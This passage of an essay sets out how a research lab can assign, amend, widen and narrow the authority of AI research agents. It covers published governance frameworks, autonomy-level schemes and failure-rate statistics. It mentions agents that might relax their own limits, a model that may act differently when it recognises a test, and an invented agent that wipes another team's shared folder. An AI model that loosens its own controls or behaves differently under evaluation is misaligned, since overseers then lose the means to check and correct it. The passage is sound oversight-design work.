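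It is safer to prevent the order. The laboratory can withhold payment details from the agents, though an unpaid order could still create a debt. It can also tell its regular vendors that only the research lead may place orders. South and colleagues' delegation token would let a vendor check an agent's authority directly, if the vendor's software supports it. If an agent needs to buy things, a payment system could enforce a spending limit. Tomašev and colleagues describe one such standard, AP2, in which a signed authorisation sets the limit.

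Row 11, which covers sharing results outside the team, needs stricter control because the agents can't undo a disclosure. The agents' account should have no way to send outside mail. The agents can draft a message, and the research lead can send it from her own account after the head of research approves it.

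## Who may change the matrix

In the sycophancy project, the scheduler rejects a 2,000 GPU-hour run that the head of research hasn't approved. But if the computing manager can raise the limit per run from 500 GPU-hours to 5,000, he can let the agents launch the same run without her approval. Anyone who can edit a row can grant the authority that row restricts, so the power to amend the matrix is itself a very broad decision right and needs its own row.

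Someone also has to control changes to the amendment row. If the head of research can rewrite the rule that limits her amendments, the rule doesn't bind her. Adding another row to protect that rule doesn't solve the problem, because the new row would need the same protection. Final control has to rest with someone whose power comes from outside the matrix. In a company this is normally the board, which gets its powers from company law and the company's founding documents.

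### The usual arrangement

Boards usually keep some matters for themselves, such as selling a division or issuing shares, and delegate most of the rest to the chief executive, who delegates parts of it further. A finance, legal or governance office keeps the matrix, checks proposed changes and circulates new versions, but it doesn't usually choose the limits.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers severe risks from the company's models and its legal duties in California and the EU, has a similar structure. Seven people or groups may propose updates, including the general counsel and the heads of two safety functions. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The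 company also commits to assessing the framework at least every 12 months. The section on updates is titled "Update and approval process", but it gives the boards "oversight" and doesn't name an approver.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk and who may change them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a log of the differences, by the day it takes effect.

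A yearly review would be too slow for a matrix that covers AI agents. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about one every five weeks, while the four before them were spread over 20 months. Anthropic (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes. For example, one version clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and another gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. If the board approved every version, as the current rule requires, a board can act fairly quickly. A matrix with limits for individual projects would change even more often, so the board shouldn't have to approve every edit.

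Some amendments remove a policy's most important limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now commits to delaying as needed only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be right, but the original limit still lasted only until the people who could amend it changed their minds.

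### Changes that nobody calls amendments

People can easily change what a rule permits in practice before anyone amends it. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reports that it replaced the tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

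A laboratory could change its agents' authority in several other ways without touching the matrix:

- An engineer edits the scheduler's settings or adds a source to the list of approved data.
- A manager grants the same exception every week.
- Someone gives the agents a new tool, or puts a new model behind the old name.
- The computing manager decides that continuing a run with different data counts as a repair, so the extra hours don't count towards the limit.

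The last case is an interpretation, which someone has to make because no rule covers every situation. Anthropic leaves interpretations to its Responsible Scaling Officer. A laboratory could also appoint an interpreter for its matrix, as long as the interpreter records each ruling and any exception that comes up three times goes to whoever approves amendments.

### Who should maintain the matrix

Five groups could plausibly maintain a research laboratory's matrix. The entries below are judgements about a typical laboratory, not measurements.

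| Group | What it knows | What it gains from wider delegation | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research leads | Which limits slow the work, and which results look doubtful | Faster results, while other teams bear part of the risk | Within a day |
| Team running the agent platform | What agents attempt and what software can enforce | Fewer complaints and more use of its platform | Within minutes |
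| Safety team | How agents fail, including in other projects | Very little, because managers blame it for accidents more than for delays | Within days |
| Central governance office | How the rows fit together and who holds each job | Little either way | Days or weeks |
| Board committee | The company's overall risk, mostly from other people's reports | A more successful company | Weeks, or days in an emergency |

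Neither the research leads nor a safety team should change the matrix alone. The leads know the work best, but their incentives favor their own projects. Suppose a higher limit on training runs would save one project $3,000 a week in waiting time, but add $1,000 a week in expected losses for that project and $4,000 for other teams that share the machines. The project's lead would see a gain of $2,000 and could approve the change in good faith, even though the laboratory as a whole would lose $2,000. A safety team may have the opposite bias, noticing the $5,000 in losses much more than the time saved, and might object even if the higher limit saved $8,000.

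The platform team enters the limits into the software, so in practice it has authority over the matrix even if it has none formally. The laboratory can reduce this authority by requiring each settings change to cite an approved amendment, and by having separate software compare the settings with the matrix every night.

A governance office is the best keeper of the document because it has the least to gain from any particular limit. It shouldn't set the limits, though, because it may not understand why a cap on repeated scoring matters. It can keep the job titles current, which is easy to neglect. OpenAI's framework gives the company's Head of Preparedness the right to propose updates. In August 2026, Calcalistech, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was distributing the Preparedness team's work among other groups. If the head's job disappeared too, nobody holds that right. The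 gap hardly matters when six others can propose updates, but if the only approver in a row held a job that no longer exists, every decision in that row could be blocked.

A board committee is too slow to approve changes to ordinary limits. If it meets every 13 weeks, a request that arrives at a random time waits six and a half weeks on average. The committee is better suited to approving the rules for amending the matrix and the laboratory's total exposure.

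Speed matters most when someone needs to reduce an agent's authority. A laboratory can let several people narrow a limit immediately and require a slower process to widen it. It can also let software withdraw authority. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that monitoring software can send the order to stop. If the system itself fails, it denies all requests for model output.

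A needless restriction can hold up a project for weeks, so the head of research should have to confirm or reverse an emergency restriction within, say, seven days. The restriction shouldn't expire automatically, because that would widen the agents' authority without anyone deciding to.

### Amendments by agents

Agents are well placed to notice that a limit is too tight because they run into it. Suppose the research agents requested 40 runs of between 500 and 600 GPU-hours last quarter, and the head of research approved all of them unchanged. An agent could draft an amendment that raises the approval threshold to 600 and list the runs that would have gone ahead without her approval. Her 40 approvals don't prove that the threshold is too low, since she may not have read the requests carefully, but she would have to consider whether it is when she reviewed the draft. If only people could propose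 amendments, the old threshold might stay in place for months because everyone was used to it.

Drafting amendments gives the agents some influence over the matrix. A limit that is too loose never blocks them, so their proposals will probably favour wider authority even if they do not seek it. The laboratory should have a person or a separate agent check for loose limits. It should also cap resubmissions, because a reviewer may eventually approve a rejected amendment through carelessness if an agent can keep resubmitting it.

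Letting agents approve amendments that widen their own authority is much harder to defend. The limits exist because the laboratory isn't sure how good the agents' judgement is, and flaws in that judgement could lead the agents to relax the limits that protect against them. Small increases also compound. Ten increases of 20% would raise a 500 GPU-hour threshold to about 3,100.

Amendments are far rarer than requests, so people can spend more time on each. This addresses the objection that a human approver may be no better, since people already approve requests they barely understand. If an amendment frees 200 runs a quarter from approval, the head of research can spend $3,000 worth of her time on it, 20 times the cost of an ordinary review in the earlier example, and the review will cost $15 per run in the first quarter.

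It isn't always obvious that an amendment widens an agent's authority. Taking permissions away from the code monitor gives the research agents more freedom, and so does removing a consulted party or changing how the scheduler counts GPU-hours. The laboratory can check an amendment against past decisions, as it would any new row. If any of those decisions would have needed less approval under the amendment, it widens somebody's authority. This test can't detect effects on actions that agents have never tried, so the laboratory should treat doubtful cases as widening authority.

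A deployment shouldn't approve amendments to the matrix proposed by another deployment of the same model. Agents could reasonably lower their own limits without approval, as long as a person is told.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide that a model is ready

The companies' published frameworks can be read as decision-rights charts. They mainly deal with whether a model is safe enough for further development or wider use, a larger decision than one about a project's training run. The OpenAI column combines the company's governance framework with its earlier *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks.

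| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company |
| Decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Board's part | Hears of the decision, and must approve it in one case | A board committee oversees the decisions |
| Outsiders' part | Reviewers comment on some reports | Experts may advise |

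Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the colleagues' criticism. The criticism gives the board information beyond the deciders' own account.

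The board and the trust must both approve the report if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already create. This exception is sensible because the argument is convenient for a company that wants to go ahead. Naming two deciders breaks the rule of one A per row, and the procedure has no tie-breaker. The lack of a tie-breaker may be an advantage if a disagreement stops the release of a dangerous model.

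Anthropic also lets employees report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be able to receive it. A laboratory should do the same for its matrix, so that complaints about the person who maintains it don't go only to that person.

OpenAI's advisory group can recommend approving a deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The leadership makes the final decision. These roles may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

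OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group's part in these reviews seems optional.

Both companies' frameworks have much less detail about research agents that work inside the company. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still appears reasonable. This review happens after the fact and covers the model as a whole. OpenAI's governance framework applies to internal use only where a model might get around the company's oversight. Neither framework lists which research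 decisions an agent may make alone or who may raise its limits.

OpenAI comes closer with a rule, reported by Raj, that every research job in which a model works as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, offers initial guidelines and describes full safety cases as something the company is still building towards. The rule would be a single row in the matrix, "run a research job with agents", but one approved job could include most of the 12 decisions in the sycophancy project, from picking a training method to leaving out a failed run.

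### The auditor and the board committee in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments, which assign roles as follows:

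| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| The company's control teams | Monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| An internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" |
| An independent committee of the board | Oversee the work, receive reports from the others and ensure that someone fixes any problems |

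The committee hears from the auditor as well as the company's own staff, so it doesn't rely only on executives for information. But none of the four commitments lets the auditor stop a training run or requires the committee's approval before a company changes its controls. A company could double its agents' spending limit, and an auditor who checked only whether the new limit was "operating as intended" might find nothing wrong. The company could close this gap by sending the auditor every amendment that widens an agent's authority and requiring the committee to approve the largest ones.

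The accord also leaves each company to choose its auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

One example of the auditor's role comes from OpenAI, which signed agreements in November 2026 with four AI research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). OpenAI said that their work supports its commitments under the accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive internal material such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

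thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that.

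Critics think the assessors' access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction on messages would matter a lot for checking a matrix, because an auditor who sees the written limits but not the conversations in which managers grant exceptions could easily miss informal changes.

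### Amending the example project's matrix

The invented laboratory could add four rows for amendments. "Anyone" includes the agents.

| | Amendment | Who may propose it | Who approves it | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Narrow the agents' authority | Anyone | Research engineer or computing manager, immediately | Research lead, head of research |
| 14 | Widen the agents' authority within the project | Anyone | Head of research, after consulting the safety team | Computing manager, governance office |
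| 15 | Widen it in ways that affect other teams or outsiders | Anyone | Head of research and safety team, jointly | Board committee |
| 16 | Change rows 13 to 16 or the default rule | Head of research | Board committee | Everyone on the project |

Row 15 has two approvers on purpose. If they disagree, the old limit stays, which is usually safer when the proposal would let agents do more.

Suppose the agents propose raising the threshold for a single run from 500 to 600 GPU-hours. The governance office applies the change to last quarter's requests, finds 40 runs that would have needed less approval, and sends the proposal to the head of research under row 14. The safety team points out that several larger runs could share one faulty script, so she keeps the weekly limit at 5,000 GPU-hours. She approves the new threshold, and the computing manager enters it with the amendment's number. If the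 engineer finds a problem two weeks later, she can lower the threshold back to 500 under row 13 without waiting for a meeting.

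## What should widen or narrow an agent's authority

When the head of research raised the threshold for a single run from 500 to 600 GPU-hours, she relied on 40 larger runs she had approved. Even if all 40 went well, the agents' true error rate could be as high as 7%. The runs also came from one model with one set of tools, so they may be a poor guide once the laboratory changes either.

### Events that should reopen a cell

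| Event | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may make different mistakes | The new model clears old files before it saves results |
| New tool or permission | The agents can do new kinds of harm | They gain write access to shared storage |
| New kind of task | The record comes from other work | They start training a model to grade replies |
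| Incident | The limit failed to prevent something it should have | A run ruins another team's data |
| Changed error rate | The limit rests on an outdated estimate | Faulty runs rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5 |
| Loss of a reviewer | Nobody has time to catch the errors | The engineer moves to another project |
| Expiry date | Conditions may have changed without anyone noticing | A quarter has passed since the last review |

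A lower error rate can justify giving an agent wider authority, as can a new tool that lets people undo an action that used to be permanent.

### Grants that expire

The Security Autonomy Matrix, a template by Zeltser for cybersecurity teams, gives every grant of authority an end date. Each row is a workflow. It records how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what risk remains, and which events or date will reopen the decision. There are five levels of autonomy:

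- L0: a person does all the work.
- L1: the AI advises, and a person performs every action.
- L2: the AI acts after a person approves each action.
- L3: the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- L4: the AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards.

An agent's level of authority depends on the kind of action (read, write, send, spend or delete). In one sample row, an agent may switch off firewall rules that nobody has used for 90 days, but an engineer must approve each permanent deletion. Once the team traces an outage to this work, it has reason to require approval for switching rules off as well. If two quarters pass without an outage or a wrong deletion, the team has reason to let the agent delete rules within limits.

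The firewall row expires every six months. When a row expires, every grant above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. Work can continue, but a person has to approve each action, and Zeltser intends this inconvenience to prompt a renewal. The template also suggests counting overdue renewals, and renewals that cite no evidence, to check whether people take the expiry dates seriously.

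The drop to L2 when a row expires applies even to reading. That would practically shut down a research agent that opens thousands of files a day, so a laboratory should let agents keep reading approved data after expiry. The values in the sample rows are invented, and Zeltser doesn't report results from organisations that use the template.

### Certificates from outside

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body certify how independently an agent may operate. They define five levels by the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", like a safety case but arguing that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body, perhaps a government agency or a nonprofit, would run its own tests before issuing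 an "autonomy certificate".

The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, although minor updates could get a faster review.

The certificate is only a proposal, and one certificate for a whole agent is too coarse to replace the matrix. For example, the sycophancy project's agents launch small runs alone but ask before large ones, so the user is an observer in one row and an approver in the next. The more useful idea is to state exactly what the evidence covers. A laboratory could note the model, prompts, tools and environment beside each cell, so anyone could tell when the evidence no longer matched the agent.

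### HAIF and its ladder of tiers

Neither scheme has a detailed procedure for choosing the level in the first place. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers one for teams that combine people and AI, especially software teams that plan their work in short cycles. HAIF stands for Human–AI Integration Framework. The team rates each task on four inputs:

- Structuredness (S) is how well defined the task's inputs, constraints and expected output are.
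- Verifiability (V) is how easily someone can check the output.
- Consequence of error (C) ranges from internal mistakes that are easy to correct to legal, financial or safety harm.
- Demonstrated capability (D) is how well the AI has done this type of task so far. The ratings are unproven, emerging, established and mature.

The ratings determine which of four tiers applies. At Tier 1, a person does the work with some help from the AI. At Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no data. At Tier 4, the AI works alone within set bounds, with periodic audits. The team can also keep AI out of a task altogether, which Bara calls "AI-restricted".

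| S | V | D | Tier if C is low | Tier if C is medium | Tier if C is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| High | High | Established | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | 2 | 1 | AI-restricted |
| Low | Any | Any | 1 | 1 | AI-restricted |
| Any | Low | Any | 1 | 1 | AI-restricted |
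| Any | Any | Unproven | 1 (pilot) | 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

An AI system can gain authority over a type of task only on evidence from lower tiers. A system that has never done that type of task starts as unproven, even if it has high benchmark scores. To move up, a task must spend at least three cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3. Its error rate must be below the tier's threshold, with no critical errors, and the team must have enough people to do the checks at the new tier.

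Demoting a task is much easier than promoting it. Any team member can do it immediately, without approval, if there is a critical error, if the error rate stays above the threshold for two consecutive cycles, or if there are too few people to check the work.

The rule about evidence is sensible, but the number of cycles is a poor measure of evidence, because after eight cycles one team may have seen 40 outputs and another 4,000. With two-week cycles, moving from Tier 1 to Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks, and Bara gives no explicit rule for what happens to the rating if the model changes during that time. The table also omits seven of the 36 combinations of S, V and D. One of them covers well-defined, easily checked tasks at which the AI's capability is emerging, a stage many tasks would pass through.

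Bara hasn't tested HAIF in the field. The paper relies on expert review, comparisons with other frameworks and an invented scenario about a six-person software team. It describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates that need calibration, and it doesn't cover agents that delegate to other agents. For research, it recommends Tier 1 as the default, with higher tiers only for well-understood subtasks such as formatting and charts. This is far more cautious than current practice at Anthropic, where Claude leads about a quarter of AI research and development.

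### How much a clean record is worth

Counting decisions instead of cycles allows a more exact answer. Suppose the agents launch *n* independent runs and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

As Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains, the next step is to take logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. This gives

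*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large *n*. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce such a record at most 5% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% certain that the rate is below 1%, because that certainty also depends on what the laboratory knew beforehand.

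| Clean runs | Time at 20 runs a week | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 week | 14% |
| 60 | 3 weeks | 5% |
| 140 | 7 weeks | 2% |
| 300 | 15 weeks | 1% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 3 years | 0.1% |

Fifteen weeks is about twice as long as the top AI model typically keeps its lead. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and 17 models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A laboratory that always switched to the leader and started a new record each time would typically reach a bound of only 2% before the next switch.

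The seven-week figure somewhat overstates the problem. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and the lead often passes between companies. A laboratory that stayed with one company's models would switch less often. But Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 came out about ten, ten and six weeks apart, which is still too little time for 300 runs.

Each failure increases the number of runs needed. With one failure in *n* runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 475 runs. With two failures, it takes about 630.

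A clean record also depends on how carefully people looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harm doesn't prove a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thorough the search was. If the research engineer notices only 60% of faulty runs, she needs about 500 apparently clean runs to support a failure rate below 1%.

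### Why 300 clean runs may mean less than they seem to

The rule of three assumes the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A program may receive a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault, or its first failure may corrupt its memory and cause more. If the agents launch 300 runs in 15 batches, and every run in a batch uses the same script, there may be only 15 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 18% instead of 1%.

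Salako and Zhao also find that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with a few. A likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas a record with none may only mean that the first cluster hasn't happened yet.

Rare, severe errors are hard to rule out from an agent's record. If one run in 10,000 deletes another team's data, 300 runs have only a 3% chance of revealing the fault. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, or almost 29 years at 20 a week. The laboratory can't realistically rely on the agent's record to decide whether to allow such risks. It has to limit the damage instead, for example by withholding permission to delete shared files.

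Agents could complete 300 test tasks in an afternoon, but the tests may not resemble real work, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A failure in testing is therefore a stronger reason to narrow an agent's authority than a perfect score is to widen it.

### Carrying a record over to a new version

When a laboratory replaces a model, it can still use some of what it learned about the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious method for using an old system's failure record to assess its replacement. According to Salako and Zhao, the method applies when there is evidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

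A simpler calculation shows why that evidence matters. Suppose the old version failed in 1% of runs, and the new one is either as good or worse. The table shows how many runs without a failure the laboratory would need to be 95% confident that the new version is as good.

| Confidence at the start | If a worse version fails in 5% of runs | If a worse version fails in 1.5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 clean runs | 148 clean runs |
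| 50% | 72 clean runs | 582 clean runs |

Well-founded confidence at the start can save months, but a higher benchmark score isn't enough to justify 90%. A new model can be better on average but worse at the task in one row. For example, a more persistent model might solve more problems but also repeat disappointing runs more often. The laboratory could give the new version last quarter's requests, have it plan each run without launching anything, and closely review the plans that differ from the old version's. This would give some evidence about the task in that row, but it wouldn't reveal errors that arise only during a run.

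### Why narrowing should be faster

One failure is stronger evidence than one success. If an agent's failure rate is either 1% or 5%, a single failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by five. A clean run lowers those odds by only about 4%, so it takes about 39 clean runs to offset one failure. Even a laboratory that weighed the evidence impartially would therefore narrow an agent's authority more quickly than it widened it.

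The costs also favour narrowing the agents' authority quickly. Narrowing it unnecessarily costs the engineer $3,000 to review a week's 20 runs and delays some results, whereas failing to narrow it when needed could let a shared fault waste the whole weekly limit of $50,000. Bara adds that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep increasing what they delegate, and making authority easy to narrow counteracts this.

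Research could stall if anyone can narrow an agent's limits at any time. Anthropic's agents already spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people, and false alarms would add to that. Suppose the agents' true error rate stays at 5%, and the laboratory narrows their authority whenever it finds two or more errors among a week's 20 runs. It would do so by chance in 26% of weeks. If the rule required two such weeks in a row, the false alarm rate would fall to 7% of two-week periods, and the laboratory would still catch a jump to a 20% error rate 87% of the time. The extra week's delay is acceptable for small training runs but too long for errors that delete data.

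Narrowing an agent's authority need not stop the work. In Bara's scenario, sampling misses a faulty software test, and the team responds by checking 25% of the tests instead of 15%, without changing the tier. Restricting one kind of action is often enough. People also need to be able to report problems without being blamed. If a report sets a colleague back a week, people may keep quiet about near misses, and the record will understate the problems.

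### One cell through an upgrade and an incident

Suppose row 6 limits the research agents to 500 GPU-hours per run, and they launch about 20 small runs a week. The laboratory then replaces the model behind the agents. The head of research decides not to credit the new model with the old one's record, so at first the research engineer must approve every run.

The earlier cost formula can turn the new record into a limit. It makes review worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* exceeds *c*, the cost of a review. After *n* reviewed runs in which she finds no errors, the upper bound on *p* × *q*, the rate of errors she would notice, is about 3/*n*. Review therefore stops being worthwhile for losses up to

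*L* = *c* × *n*/3

At $150 a review, this is $50, or 5 GPU-hours, for each clean run. The catch rate *q* drops out of the formula because the errors she misses remain a risk with or without her review.

| Time | Evidence about the new model | Largest run the agents may launch alone |
|---|---|---|
| First day | None | None |
| End of week 1 | 20 clean runs | 100 GPU-hours |
| End of week 3 | 60 clean runs | 300 GPU-hours |
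| End of week 5 | 100 clean runs | 500 GPU-hours |
| Week 6 | One failure in 101 runs | None for a day, then 320 GPU-hours |
| End of week 8 | One failure in about 160 runs | 500 GPU-hours |

The head of research signs each increase. Until then, larger runs can still go ahead if the engineer approves them, so the project slows down but doesn't stop.

The engineer's time costs $15,000 over the first five weeks, because she has to review every run to build the record. If the laboratory upgraded every seven weeks, the agents would be on trial for five of every seven weeks. The laboratory could skip every second upgrade, or start the new model at 100 GPU-hours if the model's plans for last quarter's requests looked sound. Both options seem better than granting the full limit on the first day.

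On the Monday of week 6, the engineer finds that an overnight run has wiped a folder in shared storage that another team needed. She stops all launches because she doesn't yet know the cause. By the afternoon, she sees in the logs that the new model clears the output folder before saving, which the old model never did. All 100 trial runs had saved to the project's own storage, so their clean record contained no evidence about shared folders. Saving to a shared folder was a new kind of task, so the cell should have been reopened before the run started.

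She withdraws the agents' permission to write to shared storage, which fixes the immediate problem. She also lowers the limit to 320 GPU-hours in case the new model has other unnoticed behaviors. The formula gives this figure with 4.7 in place of 3. The head of research confirms both changes that week. After about 58 more clean runs, the limit returns to 500.

The agents don't get their access to shared storage back on the same schedule, because no feasible number of clean runs would rule out another rare deletion. The computing manager offers to keep nightly copies of the shared folders. Under Zeltser's rules, wiping a folder counts as deletion even if a copy exists, because the copy may be missing or out of date. The agents therefore have to ask the engineer each time they want to save to shared storage.
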